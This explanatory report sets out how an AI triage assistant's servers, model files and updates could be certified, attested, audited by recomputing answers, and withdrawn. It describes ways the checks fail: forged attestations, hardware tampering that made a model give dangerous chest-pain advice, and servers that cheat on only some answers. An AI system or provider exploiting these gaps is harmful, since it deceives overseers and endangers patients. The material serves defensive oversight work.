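| 1. Certificate chain | Each report's signature leads back to the chip maker's root key | Someone may have forged or altered the report, or the chip may not be genuine | Block the server and treat it as a possible attack |
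| 2. Revocation status | The maker has not revoked any certificate in the chain | The chip may be genuine, but its maker no longer vouches for its key | Block the server and ask the maker why |
| 3. Freshness | The report contains the nonce the verifier just sent | The report is old or answers someone else's request | Send one new nonce, then block the server if it fails again |
| 4. Reference values | Every measurement matches an approved value | Someone has altered or updated the firmware or software | Block the server and find the part that differs |
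| 5. Certified configuration | The approved parts form a combination that the certifier tested | Every part may be genuine, but the certificate doesn't cover the server | Restore the listed configuration |

A server can pass the fourth check and fail the fifth, for example if it runs a driver that NVIDIA has approved but the certification body hasn't tested. A server with seven working GPUs could also produce seven perfect reports, but the certificate covers eight GPUs.

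The revocation check can end without an answer if NVIDIA's online service is down. The hospital could accept the previous day's answer for a limited time and then switch the assistant off. Nurses ranked patients before the assistant existed, so refusing an unverified server is usually the safer choice.

Under *Part E* of the rules from Ontario's Alcohol and Gaming Commission, game software that fails its own authentication must stop safely and notify the operator. The result goes into a report that nobody can alter and that identifies the software that failed. The triage screen should likewise show no urgency level if the server behind it has failed a check.

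### What a pass leaves unproved

The reports mainly describe the server as it started. To cover the time after startup, Spina and colleagues recommend collecting new evidence every 60 seconds by default. A server that sends nothing for two intervals counts as failed, and a failure cancels all earlier results, including unexpired ones. But an attacker who imitates the server's normal activity would raise no alarm, and GPU makers have no standard way of reporting what a GPU is doing.

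In October 2026, Scripps News carried a CNN report that the security firm Eclypsium had tampered with a model through its server hardware, causing it to tell a user with chest pain to stay at home. NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of such attacks and that strong memory protections can block them. The certified configuration should therefore list those protections, and the verifier should check that they are on.

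Trusting a pass also means trusting the reference values. If the certification body listed the wrong file, by mistake or under pressure, a server running the wrong model would pass. Outsiders can't easily check a compressed file by compressing the original model themselves. In a pilot experiment in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), honest conversions of one model produced three different files, none of which matched the published file. The paper recommends that whoever compresses a model sign a record of the original weights, the settings and the software environment, so that others can repeat the conversion.

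Nor does a pass show that the approved model behaves well, because attestation identifies software without judging it.

The evidence also covers only the machine that produced it. A busy doctor might ask a public chatbot instead, or a technician might set up a spare computer with a 4-bit copy of the model. The patient-record system can refuse to send data to either, but it can't stop someone from typing in the symptoms.

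The equivalent for governments is undeclared computing. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing a known data centre's power use and network traffic with the work its owner has declared. Finding a hidden data centre would depend more on whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and interviews with staff.

Finally, a pass can be trusted only if the genuine chip alone can sign with its key. In 2025, researchers with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment showed how to forge attestations that verifiers would accept, including for NVIDIA's protected GPUs, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. Intel and AMD responded that their products' protections don't cover attacks requiring physical access. A locked server room reduces this risk for the hospital, but a regulator that distrusts the hospital needs evidence from another source.

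Four remedies are available, and each covers a different part of the problem:

| Remedy | What it helps to catch | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Independent verifier | A company that vouches for its own machines | Evidence forged with a genuine key |
| Public log of approved software | Secret or altered reference values | Whether the approved software is any good |
| Physical inspection | Added hardware and undeclared machines on the site | What happens between visits |
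| Recomputing a sample of answers | A wrong model, altered weights or wrong settings | Whether the approved model gives good advice |

### Verifiers independent of the chip maker

Spina and colleagues distinguish three ways for evidence to reach the hospital. The hospital's verifier can check the signatures directly against the chip maker's root key. Alternatively, a cloud provider can check them and pass on a signed verdict, or the chip maker can do so through its own online service. Spina and colleagues don't rank these routes, because hospitals and other users are willing to trust different parties, but they want every piece of evidence labeled with the route it took.

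The hospital might check a server's CPU report itself and leave the same server's GPU reports to NVIDIA's service. Even if it checked the GPU reports itself, it would still depend on NVIDIA for the revocation status and the approved measurements.

Outside verifiers are starting to appear. InfoQ (2026) reported that DigiCert, which issues digital certificates, is providing attestation for Google Cloud's protected machines independently of Google's own verification. This means the company renting out a machine is no longer the only one vouching for it. But an outside verifier relies on the same chip keys, so it would also accept a report forged with a genuine key.

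A stronger defence is to have hardware from two unrelated companies attest to the same component. The hospital's nine reports don't provide this, because each covers a different part of the server. Someone who could forge the CPU's report could misstate which inference engine was running, and the eight GPU reports would contain nothing to contradict it.

### Apple's public log

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone, and it combines attestation with a public log of approved software. Apple introduced it in 2024 on servers with its own chips. Apple's description of the system, published with an audit by Ernst & Young (2026), explains how the log controls which servers receive users' data:

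1. Apple records the measurements of approved software in the log.
2. Before a new server goes into service, Apple checks that it arrived exactly as it left the factory and that its software matches the log. Several people have to take part. The server gets its certificate only after passing five checks.
3. A user's phone encrypts each request for a particular server, and sends it only if that server's measurements are in the log.

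Apple also publishes the software itself. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* presents tools that outsiders can use to study the system and describes rewards for reporting flaws.

In June 2026, Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, using NVIDIA GPUs and Intel CPUs. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the company keeps a ledger of every Google machine in the system and can add entries but not change old ones. For components that could leak users' data, the evidence has to rest on hardware from at least two independent vendors, so a forger would have to defeat more than one vendor's hardware. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), two Google engineers, wrote that the platform meets Apple's goals, but Google helped to build it.

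Ernst & Young concluded that Apple's controls over preparing and checking its servers were effective from May 2025 to April 2026, before the extension to Google. The auditors did not assess the AI's performance or the physical security at three companies that house some of the servers.

A certification body could keep a similar log of the digests it has approved. Suppliers, researchers and rival laboratories could all see the entries, so the body could not quietly give one hospital a different list from the others. It would also be more independent than Apple, which approves its own software. But Apple controls the phones too, so it can make them refuse an unlisted server, whereas each hospital would have to build the same refusal into its patient-record system.

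Spina and colleagues would also put the verifiers' results in a public log. If a verifier told the hospital that a server had passed while the log showed a failure, the mismatch would expose the verifier.

### How inspectors check gambling machines

Slot machines started to become computers in the 1980s, and thieves began altering their software to steal from casinos. Toms (2023), in *Empowering Regulators with GAT*, describes the response from the viewpoint of Gaming Laboratories International, a test laboratory. The company tests a machine's software, certifies it for a jurisdiction and computes its "signature", which in this trade means a digest. Inspectors can later check the software on the casino floor against that signature.

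The Washington State Gambling Commission's *EagleCheck and manufacturer signature list downloads* describes the same comparison for software arriving at casinos. The commission computes its signatures with MD5 and SHA-1, two old methods for which researchers have constructed pairs of different files with the same signature. A dishonest manufacturer could in principle submit one file for approval and install the other. A joint certificate should use SHA-256, which the commission's checking tool also supports.

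In the traditional field check, the inspector switches the machine off, removes the storage and reads it on separate equipment. This takes time and can damage the storage, and the machine may not restart properly. A newer method, the Gaming Authentication Terminal, lets the inspector connect a laptop and tell the machine to compute its own signatures. The inspector can start the check on a whole row of machines and collect the results afterwards.

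Toms raises the objection that a hacker could program the machine to return the right signatures. He first answers that someone checked the software before installation, but that doesn't help if the hacker changed it later. His better answer is that inspectors can still remove the storage and check it at any time. He describes the new method as a complement to traditional verification.

In Australia, the Office of Liquor and Gaming Regulation's *Program Storage Device Verification* (2023) combines the two methods for machines in Queensland:

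1. The inspector removes the memory that starts the machine and checks it in a separate reader.
2. With that memory back in place, the inspector restarts the machine and opens a checking function, which has to run before as much of the other software as possible.
3. The inspector enters a number called a seed, which does the same job as a nonce.
4. The machine computes a digest from the seed and its stored software, and displays it so that the inspector can compare it with the expected result.

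The inspector can trust the machine's answer about the rest of the software because the part that computes it has passed a separate check. The rules also assume that someone has examined that part's source code. Evaluators may fill the other storage with garbage to confirm that the code in start-up memory runs nothing from it. The machine must also be able to list every storage device and empty socket.

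GPU attestation follows the same principle, but a hospital inspector can't extract and read a B200's start-up code. The hospital has to trust NVIDIA for that step, perhaps with support from an outside review of the firmware.

An inspector could still do a lot in the hospital's server room:

- count the GPUs and look for devices that are not on the certified list
- check the locks, the seals and the record of who has entered
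- send the server a new nonce from the inspector's own laptop
- copy the model files to a separate computer and compute their digests there
- ask staff which other AI tools they use for triage.

Toms suggests checking a gambling machine when it is new, after a move, after a jackpot and at random. The hospital's equivalent of the jackpot check would be a check after the assistant underestimated a patient's symptoms and the patient came to harm.

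### Recomputing answers on trusted machines

An inspection can't show what the GPUs computed for a particular patient last Tuesday. To check that, someone has to repeat the calculation on a machine they trust. The triage model suits this well because its weights are open. The certifier could run the approved configuration in its own laboratory, on a random sample of the hospital's questions and answers with the patients' names removed.

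In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) tested a way to check that an answer came from the claimed model even when rounding differs slightly between machines. A language model usually picks its tokens partly at random, using numbers generated from a seed. A checker with the same seed should pick almost all the same tokens. The checker feeds the question and the finished answer into its own copy of the model in one pass, without generating the answer again, and sees which token that copy would have picked at each point. Each disagreement gets a score, which is higher if the copy clearly preferred another token, and the checker averages the scores over many tokens.

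With honest machines, over 98% of tokens matched. With small faults, the share was often still above 95%, so a single token is weak evidence and the checker has to combine many. Karvonen and colleagues measured detection at a false-alarm rate of 1%, using models with 8 to 30 billion parameters:

- Replacing a 16-bit model with a 4-bit copy was detectable almost perfectly within about 300 tokens, or two triage answers.
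- Storing only the model's working memory at 8 bits took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect, or 5 to 25 triage answers.
- The smallest faults, such as a slightly higher setting for randomness, were hard to detect for the 30-billion-parameter model when the honest runs came from two types of GPU. When the checker used the same GPU type and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough.

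The certifier should therefore check the hospital's answers on B200s with the same engine. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a weekly check would wrongly flag an honest hospital about once every two years, so a first alarm should lead to a larger sample, not a penalty.

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit for companies that keep their weights secret. With each answer, the server commits to the scores it gave the candidate tokens. The auditor poses as an ordinary user and then asks for proof. The server must repeat the calculation at 32 bits in a protected CPU and report how far the original scores were from the precise ones. For a 70-billion-parameter model, this took about 400 times as long as producing the original answer.

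The method flags only some altered answers. If every answer comes from the wrong model and the method flags a share *d* of them, the number of answers needed for a 95% chance of at least one flag is:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − d)

The table applies this formula to the lowest detection rates that Guo and colleagues measured.

| Change to the model | Share of altered answers flagged | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
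| 70 billion parameters, 8 bits instead of 16 | 5.3% | about 55 |
| 32 billion parameters, 8 bits instead of 16 | 1.3% | about 230 |
| 8 billion parameters instead of 70 billion | 42% | 6 |
| 14 billion parameters instead of 32 billion | 96% | 1 |

The hospital sees about 27 emergency patients a day, so even 230 answers would take less than nine days to collect. A server that cheats on only some answers is harder to catch. To catch one that cheats on a tenth of its answers, Guo and colleagues propose auditing 3,000 requests a day and rejecting the server if more than three are flagged. They calculate that this would have at least a 30% chance of catching the server on any one day and would almost certainly catch it within a month.

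The researchers estimate a false-alarm rate below 1 in 100,000 answers, but they extrapolated this from only a few thousand honest answers, none of which were flagged. They also treated a model running at 16 bits as honest and one running at 8 bits as cheating. The hospital's approved model already uses 8 bits, so the certifier would have to reset the thresholds and measure how well the method detects a 4-bit copy. Since the prototype relies on a protected CPU, someone who could forge attestations might also be able to forge the proof. Recomputing in the certifier's laboratory avoids that weakness.

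An exact comparison would remove the need for thresholds, because any mismatch would count as a failure. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, A100 GPUs from two providers gave bit-for-bit identical results when the software and other settings were the same. The server also has to record one extra number, the count of requests it processed together at each step. The exception was an older routine for some compressed models, which gave different results on every run, so the certifier should exclude such routines from the certified configuration.

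The same test could expose some hidden work on the server, because an unreported request changes the batch size and often the rounding. It would miss some requests, because some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results, and batch size stopped affecting how the model processed questions longer than about 4,000 tokens.

A hospital that used a supplier's online service instead of its own server would have fewer ways to check the model. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security methods, the only check of this kind that a customer can run alone compares a sample of the service's answers with answers from a reference copy. This check had a 77.4% chance of detecting a typical alteration.

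Cryptographic proofs need neither trusted hardware nor a second copy of the model, but they are extremely slow. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports a proof, based on a sample of the model's layers, for a single run of a 70-billion-parameter model. It took about 13.9 hours to produce and 46 seconds to check. That delay is too long for a patient with chest pain, but not for a court settling a dispute about one answer.

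## Keeping a certificate valid through updates

The hospital's verifier checks the triage server against a fixed list of approved versions, which starts to go out of date the day the certification body publishes it. NVIDIA will release drivers that close security holes, volunteers will fix bugs in the inference engine, and the supplier will want to improve the model. Each time, the hospital has to either skip the update or invalidate its certificate.

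The United States and Canada have faced this conflict since 1995, when they began validating encryption products together. NIST, the US standards institute, describes it as a dilemma because security advice is to patch promptly, but a patch can change a product or its surroundings and so invalidate the configuration the laboratory tested.

### Encryption products under FIPS 140

FIPS 140 is the US and Canadian governments' standard for cryptographic modules, the software libraries and devices that encrypt data and manage keys. The maker hires an accredited laboratory to test the module. NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security then review the laboratory's report and issue the certificate.

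US federal agencies must use validated modules wherever they need encryption, so the rule would apply to the invented hospital if it belonged to the US Department of Veterans Affairs. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025) treats unvalidated encryption as no protection. If a federal hospital replaced its validated library with a patched version that had not yet been validated, the patient symptoms it sent would count as unencrypted under the rule.

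The certificate names the module's version and the "operational environments" in which the laboratory tested it, such as a particular operating system on a particular processor. A maker of software validated at the lowest of the standard's four security levels may also declare that the unchanged code works on other compatible systems. The validation then covers those systems too, but NIST and its Canadian partner make no statement about whether the module works correctly there. Users may also move a module to other compatible systems, but any change they make to the module ends its validation.

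Self-declaration is tolerable for encryption because a given key and message have one correct result on every machine, and a simple test can check for it. A triage model has no single correct output to check against, and its answers can change with the engine and the chip, so a supplier's claim that it "also works" on another GPU would be much less reliable.

The rules for devices are more useful to a joint certifier, because the amount of testing depends on which part differs. If two versions of a device differ only in the size of their hard disks, the laboratory needs little more than proof that both exist. A different type of flash memory requires a small set of tests, and a different main processor requires the full set of regression tests, which check that a change has not broken anything. For the hospital, a larger disk could need only paperwork, while a new type of GPU would need the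 full equivalence test.

### What a patch does to a validation

A patched module is not validated until a laboratory has examined the change and NIST has accepted the result. The manual lists twelve kinds of submission, and these five matter most for updates:

| Change | What the laboratory does | What happens to the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes that don't affect security | Confirms this and tests the requirements involved, on at least one configuration | Same certificate, new version, same expiry date |
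| New operating environment, module unchanged | Runs the full regression tests there | NIST adds the environment to the same certificate |
| Repair of a published vulnerability | Tests the requirements involved and a shorter set of regression tests | Same certificate, but NIST normally removes the old version |
| Changes to less than 30% of the security features | Tests the requirements involved and runs the full regression tests | New certificate with a new term of up to five years |
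| Anything larger | Tests the whole module again | New certificate |

The 30% limit applies separately to each kind of feature, such as algorithms, keys and self-tests. A maker that changes two of a module's ten security services has changed 20% of them.

Repairs take the third route, which is meant to be quick. While the laboratory and NIST are checking the repair, the federal hospital can run either the old version, which is validated but vulnerable, or the repaired one, which isn't validated yet. Once they finish, NIST usually removes the old version from the certificate, so a hospital that waited has to switch at once.

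### A year in the queue

A module can spend most of its time at NIST waiting. *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, from sec-certs, a project that tracks security certificates, shows an Amazon security component on NIST's public list for at least 377 days, 329 of them waiting for a review to start. The review and the questions and corrections that followed took 48 days. Lawlor (2025), of the testing laboratory Lightship Security, advises makers to use standard implementations where they can, because these reduce validation delays.

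New features can take longer still. Version 3.5 of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, came out in April 2025 with algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. Version 3.5 was certified about 19 months later, in November 2026, according to *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026). Even then, customers whose products have the library built in must wait for the maker to release a new build. The hospital would have the same problem with an inference engine that its supplier ships as a sealed package.

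Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in their April draft, *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, that reviews have struggled to keep pace with the number of modules and the speed of software releases. They demonstrate a system in which laboratories submit test evidence in a structured form that software can help to check. This should shorten the reviewers' work, but not the laboratories'.

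### September 2026

A sound product can also lose its certified status when the standard changes, even if the product hasn't been modified. FIPS 140-3 replaced FIPS 140-2 in 2019, and NIST kept the old certificates valid until September 2026. *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) gives 21 September as the date they move to the "historical" list.

Historical status is milder than revocation because an agency may keep using a historical module if it judges the risk acceptable, whereas a revoked certificate no longer counts as evidence of compliance. Before the move, NIST promised in its *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* to keep supporting the purchase and use of such modules in existing systems. But under the manual, a validation can become historical because the module contains another module whose validation is historical.

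Many replacement modules were not ready in July 2026, when FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal use, counted 285 modules in review and 234 in laboratory testing. It told cloud providers whose new module was still in the queue either to adopt it before validation finished or to stay on the historical module, and to record the choice as a risk in either case.

The queue seems to have shrunk since. NIST's *Modules In Process List* contained 181 modules on 30 November, over a third fewer than FedRAMP's July figure for reviews, if the two counts measure the same thing. Only 13 of the 172 modules listed by name were still waiting for a review to begin, although one had been waiting since August 2025. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016), last updated in November 2026, still gives over 1,000 active certificates, but Hurst's collection of FIPS 140-3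 records held 854 in December, so NIST's figure may date from before the move.

A joint certificate needs as careful a plan for the end of a test standard as for a patch. If every AI certificate issued under the old standard expired on the same day, hospitals would all need new evaluations at once.

### Approving changes before they happen

In the US, the maker of a medical device that uses AI can describe future changes in its application, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve them together with the device. Congress wrote this "predetermined change control plan" into law in December 2022, and the FDA published final guidance for AI software two years later.

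The plan has three parts. The first describes the modifications in enough detail for the maker to test each one. The second, the modification protocol, sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, measure its performance against fixed acceptance criteria, and release the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change, alone and together with the others. The plan authorises only changes that follow it and meet the criteria, which the maker documents and releases without a new application.

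A plan for the triage assistant might include this entry:

- **Modification:** install a new release of the same inference engine, with the same model files, precision and GPUs.
- **Protocol:** run the agreed patient cases on the complete new configuration, and reject the release if it fails the equivalence test or misses more heart attacks than the limit allows.
- **Impact assessment:** new default settings could change answers for patients between two urgency levels, so doctors read every case whose level moved.

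An early plan of this kind covered Caption Guidance, Caption Health's software for taking ultrasound images of the heart. It tells the user how to move the probe and judges whether the picture is good enough. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, before Congress had written such plans into law. In one of the supporting studies, eight nurses without ultrasound expertise used the software, and five cardiologists judged their images good enough for diagnosis. The FDA later drew attention to the maker's use of a change control plan to cover future modifications.

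When a later device seeks approval by comparison with an earlier one, the law requires that it be compared with the version the FDA reviewed, without any changes later made under the plan. Otherwise each new product could be slightly worse than the last updated one, and the declines could add up. The triage certifier compares every new runtime with the original reference for the same reason.

Planning ahead works best for changes the supplier can foresee. The supplier can't write a specific entry for a driver flaw that hasn't been discovered yet. The plan can still cover any driver release that changes nothing else on the list, provided the tests are strict enough to catch problems the supplier didn't expect.

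### Auditing the car maker's update process

Cars now receive software updates over the internet, sometimes for functions that an authority has approved, such as steering or braking. UN Regulation 156, adopted in 2020, covers such updates in countries that use the UN's vehicle approval system, including EU members and Japan.

Vehicle approvals under UN regulations use an identifier for approval-relevant software, called the RXSWIN. The X stands for the number of the regulation, so steering software approved under Regulation 79 has an R79SWIN. If an update changes the software so much that the approval must be extended or replaced, the manufacturer must change the identifier. An update to the music player, for example, does not change the steering identifier. An inspector can read the identifier through the car's diagnostic port, or the manufacturer can give the authority a list linking software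 versions to approvals.

The other element is an audit of how the manufacturer handles updates. The manufacturer must be able to identify which cars an update will reach, whether it suits their hardware, and whether it affects any approved function or the safety of the car. It must also keep a register of the software versions behind each identifier, with data for checking that nobody has altered them. The authority's certificate for this process lasts at most three years. Once it has issued the certificate, the authority needs to examine only the updates that affect an approval.

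This saves the most work, but it leaves the first judgement to the manufacturer. A careless or dishonest one could classify a change to the brakes as irrelevant, and the identifier would stay the same. An unchanged identifier can also cover several versions of the software, which is a problem for the hospital because the verifier needs digests. A joint certifier would have to publish a signed list of all the digests that belong to each identifier.

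The method's usefulness also depends on how many updates don't affect the approved functions. A car's music player can be largely separate from its brakes, but the triage server's driver, engine and model all help to produce the urgency level, so most significant updates to the server would count as relevant.

Regulation 156 also requires a car to return to its previous software, or to a safe state, if an update fails. The hospital should likewise keep its last working configuration in case an update fails. But that configuration may contain the security hole the update was meant to close, so the verifier should accept it only while it remains on the certifier's list.

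### Sorting changes by their effect

Common Criteria uses impact analysis, in which the maker reports every change and explains which earlier test results it affects. The certification body then decides whether the change is minor or major. If it is minor, the body can extend the certificate to the new version without a new laboratory evaluation. A major change goes back to the laboratory, which reuses the results that still hold. The EU's version of the scheme also lets a maker have a patch procedure approved with the product, partly so that urgent repairs don't have to wait for the normal process.

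Impact analysis works when engineers can trace a change to its consequences. If a programmer corrects a spelling mistake in a menu, engineers can show that no security function uses that text. Smart-card certifiers classify chip changes in a similar way, but a change they rightly consider minor for security could still alter a model's answers.

The size of a change is a poor guide to its effect on a language model. The repetition penalty that lowered one model's score so much in Pape and colleagues' maths test would be a tiny fraction of the engine by FIPS 140's way of counting changes. A new GPU is a much larger change, yet it may hardly affect accuracy. The certifier should therefore use impact analysis to decide which tests to run, and the test results to decide whether a change is minor.

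The EU AI Act's test of "substantial modification" gives a supplier a legal reason, as well as a practical one, to write down its planned changes in advance.

### Thirty-six months of work in a year

Suppose the invented triage assistant receives 4 driver updates, 6 engine updates and 2 model updates in a year, and the certifier needs three months to evaluate each one:

(4 + 6 + 2) × 3 = 36 months of evaluation

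If an update arrived each month, one team would finish four of the twelve by the end of the year. The first would reach the hospital three months after it arrived, and the twelfth 25 months after it arrived.

Three teams could do the work in parallel, but they might then pass updates that haven't been tested together. Suppose one team starts on a new driver in January and another on a new engine in February, each using the old version of the other part. By May, both updates have passed and the hospital wants to install them together, but nobody has tested the new driver with the new engine.

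The certifier could instead evaluate all the updates from each quarter as one package. Four evaluations would take 12 months, so a single team could just keep up. But a driver released the day after one package closed would wait three months for the next one to close and another three for its evaluation, which is a long time if the driver fixes a security hole.

Automatic equivalence tests would save far more. For each driver or engine update, a program would score the complete new configuration on the cases that the doctors had already graded. At the speed measured for a larger model on eight protected B200s, 4,200 cases would take about 12 minutes. If 5% of the answers differed in substance from the reference, doctors would spend about seven hours reading them. A week per update would also leave time for security checks, tests at different batch sizes and paperwork.

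The ten driver and engine updates would then take ten weeks, or 2.3 months, and the two model updates would still take six months. The total also depends on how often a harmless update fails by chance. With 2,425 cases, an update exactly as safe as the reference has an 80% chance of passing, so if all ten were that safe, two would fail on average. If each failure led to a full evaluation, that would add six months. With about 4,200 cases, the chance of passing rises to 95%, and the expected extra time falls to a month and a half.

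| Approach | Months of evaluation in the year |
|---|---|
| Full evaluation of every update | 36 |
| One package each quarter | 12 |
| Automatic tests with 2,425 cases for drivers and engines | about 14 |
| Automatic tests with 4,200 cases for drivers and engines | about 10 |
| The same, with one model update approved in advance | about 8 |

The first automatic option takes more evaluation time than the quarterly packages, but most updates would reach the hospital within about a week. The larger test is clearly worth the effort, because doctors have to agree on the urgency levels only once, which would take them 140 hours for 4,200 cases at two minutes each.

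The last row assumes that one model update is a retraining that the supplier described in its plan, and that testing it takes one month instead of three. The certifier would need new test cases, in case the supplier's training data included some of the old ones.

These figures rest on the generous assumption that an update which passes the behaviour test needs only a brief security check. A new driver could leave every urgency level unchanged and still let the server's administrator read patients' data. The certifier would need evidence from NVIDIA or an outside reviewer that the protection still works, and if getting it took longer than a week, that wait would determine how soon the update could be approved.

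### Urgent repairs

Some repairs can't wait even a week. If criminals are already using a flaw in the hospital's driver to break into servers, running the certified version is probably more dangerous than running an untested repair. The certifier could provisionally list the repaired driver for perhaps 14 days, provided NVIDIA has signed it and nothing else has changed. The verifier would mark the server as provisionally approved, and the triage screen would show this to the nurses. If the driver hadn't passed the equivalence test by the deadline, the approval would lapse.

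A flaw that an attacker can use only by opening the server is less urgent because the machine is in a locked room. The hospital could keep the certified driver for that week or do without the assistant.

### Changes that no plan should cover

Some updates should always go back to the certifier for a full evaluation, however well they do in automatic tests:

- **A different base model.** The equivalence test looks for a small rise in known kinds of error. A new model may make new kinds of mistake, including ones that nobody put in the test cases.
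- **A different compression method or fewer bits.** Kadadekar's compressed models sometimes kept their general quality while refusing far fewer harmful requests.
- **A new use or new patients.** Cases from adults reveal nothing about how the assistant would rank a feverish baby.
- **New abilities.** If the assistant gains a tool for ordering blood tests, comparing urgency levels won't show whether it orders the right ones.
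- **A repair for bad advice.** A filter that reacts to the word "chest" might pass every test while the model underneath still underrates heart attacks.
- **Changes to the safeguards.** These include the attestation software, the test cases, the scoring program, the pass mark and the update plan itself.

A supplier that could change the pass mark under its own plan could approve almost any update. The supplier should therefore only submit the update. The certification body should keep the test cases and the scoring program, run the test itself or have protected hardware attest to it, and sign the new reference values.

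## Suspending and withdrawing a certificate

Some faults can't wait for a tested update, and no update can repair a false test record. In these cases, the certification body has to suspend the triage assistant's certificate or withdraw it permanently. Both are legal acts by which the body takes back its own statement. Revocation is the technical counterpart, in which verifiers, key services or machines stop accepting something they accepted before. If the body withdraws the certificate but nobody carries out the revocation, the hospital's server will keep ranking patients as before.

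The legal act of suspending or withdrawing a certificate matters even without revocation. The supplier can no longer sell the assistant as certified, and a hospital that knowingly kept using it would struggle to justify doing so to a court or an insurer. Issuers also carry more responsibility than they used to. Eurosmart's *The new paradigm of security certification of chip-based identity documents*, an industry guide from before the EU's current scheme took effect, explains that older European certificates showed only that a product met its requirements when the issuer certified it. Under the EU scheme, a valid certificate is supposed to mean that the product still meets them, so an issuer that knows of a serious flaw and leaves the certificate in place is misleading everyone who relies on it.

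### Five reasons to end a certificate

| Reason | Example | Who can act | What changes in the server's reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the chip | A new attack on the B200's firmware exposes patients' data | The GPU's certifier, NVIDIA and the joint certifier | Nothing |
| Harmful behaviour | The assistant underrates strokes | The joint certifier or a market surveillance authority | Nothing |
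| Stolen key | Someone extracts a GPU's signing key | NVIDIA, which can revoke that key's digital certificate | Nothing |
| False evidence | The supplier hid failed test runs | The joint certifier | Nothing |
| Lapsed supervision | The supplier refuses a yearly audit | The joint certifier | Nothing |

In all five cases the server keeps producing the same valid reports until someone changes what the verifier accepts. The hospital can switch the assistant off at any time without asking anyone. A national authority may want to act before the issuer does, as several did with the 737 MAX.

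According to Eurosmart, a certificate should be suspended while the maker repairs a flaw within a short time, and withdrawn if the repair fails. Suspension is also appropriate when a supplier refuses an audit, because the supplier can still let the auditors in. If a supplier hides test failures, the certificate should be withdrawn, because the certifier can no longer trust the rest of the supplier's file.

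Publicly known vulnerabilities may explain few of the certificates that end early. *sec-certs* (2023), a paper on security certification under Common Criteria, found 43 certificates that were valid for less than a year, and only two of the certified products had a publicly recorded vulnerability. The researchers suspect that makers mostly end certificates early for other reasons, but public records don't show whether a certificate was withdrawn or was issued for a short term.

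A maker can also avoid withdrawal by narrowing what the certificate covers. *sec-certs* describes several updates to certified products in which a known flaw was handled by arguing that it lay outside the evaluated part, with the reasoning in an unpublished report. Another update only changed the manual, to keep a vulnerable feature switched off. The triage supplier might respond to missed strokes by removing stroke patients from the intended use. That would be useless, because nurses would need to know who was having a stroke before deciding whether to use the assistant. If a maker narrows the scope after a fault, the certifier should treat the change as a new application.

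### One flaw, hundreds of certificates

The joint certificate depends on the GPU's certificate, but not the reverse. If the triage assistant underrates strokes, the certifier can withdraw its joint certificate without affecting the B200's. If the B200's firmware has a flaw, every joint certificate that lists that firmware is in doubt. A fault in an open-weight model falls between these cases, because it may affect every supplier that built a product on the same weights.

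In *Chain of trust*, Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) used data from November 2023 to trace this kind of dependence among the certificates of 5,394 Common Criteria products. The most widely used chip supported 77 other certified products, directly or through other components. The ten most relied-on products, all chips, affected 23% of all valid smart cards. For 15 clusters of related products, the researchers estimated that a critical flaw in a cluster's most widely used component could reach 70% of that cluster on average. They left out the largest cluster, with 707 products, because it was too big to check by hand. Reliance on a flawed chip also doesn't prove that a product is exposed, since the product may never use the faulty function.

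A similar pattern in AI would leave the certifier with a long queue. Suppose 50 suppliers each have four certified products on the B200, and NVIDIA repairs a serious flaw in its firmware. The certifier would have to test all 200 products with the new release. At one week each, five teams would need 40 weeks, and the hospital at the end of the queue would be without its assistant for most of a year. The certifier should decide in advance which products to test first. It could also leave certificates in force where the flaw is hard to exploit.

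The certifier also has to find the 200 products. Common Criteria has no official list of dependencies, so Janovsky and colleagues trained software to identify them from PDF documents, with an error rate of about 10%. They found that products often kept relying on a component for more than a year after its certificate had ended. For example, a German device for medical practices received a new certificate in June 2023, although its documents still named a smart card whose certificate had ended almost three years earlier. The documents may have been out of date. The joint certifier's record of dependencies should therefore be public and machine-readable, and it should cover firmware releases, engines and libraries as well as chips.

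### How long a withdrawn certificate keeps working

The certifier can turn a withdrawal into a technical effect in several ways, and each has its own delay:

- **Published status list.** The certifier signs a file with the status of every certificate, and verifiers download it at intervals. Someone who controls the network could block new lists, so each one needs an expiry date after which verifiers reject it.
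- **Online status query.** The verifier asks the certifier at each connection. The answer is current, but the hospital then depends on the certifier's service being available.
- **Short-lived credential.** The server gets a signed pass that expires after a set time. To revoke it, the certifier stops renewing it.
- **Changed reference values.** The certifier removes the digests of the withdrawn configuration, and the server's next report fails.
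- **Refusal to release the weights' key.** A key service stops decrypting the model. This works only when a server loads the weights, so a server that restarts once a month could keep running for a month. It has no effect on an open-weight model such as the triage assistant's.

The draft from MITRE and its partners contains the strictest timing rules, which depend on how often the server reports. The default is every minute, but an operator can choose a longer interval. With five-minute reports, the verifier would notice a changed reference value within five minutes and would treat a server that sent no reports as failed after ten. Spina and colleagues also recommend that the credentials services use to identify themselves to each other last no more than two or three intervals, here 10 to 15 minutes. Relying parties can request an extra report at any time, so the certifier could ask all of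 them to do this as soon as it withdraws a certificate.

The draft recommends replacing a failed server with one built from scratch instead of repairing it in place. The replacement must pass every check before it receives any keys. The hospital has only one server, so it would have to reinstall the approved software on that machine, and the assistant would be unavailable in the meantime.

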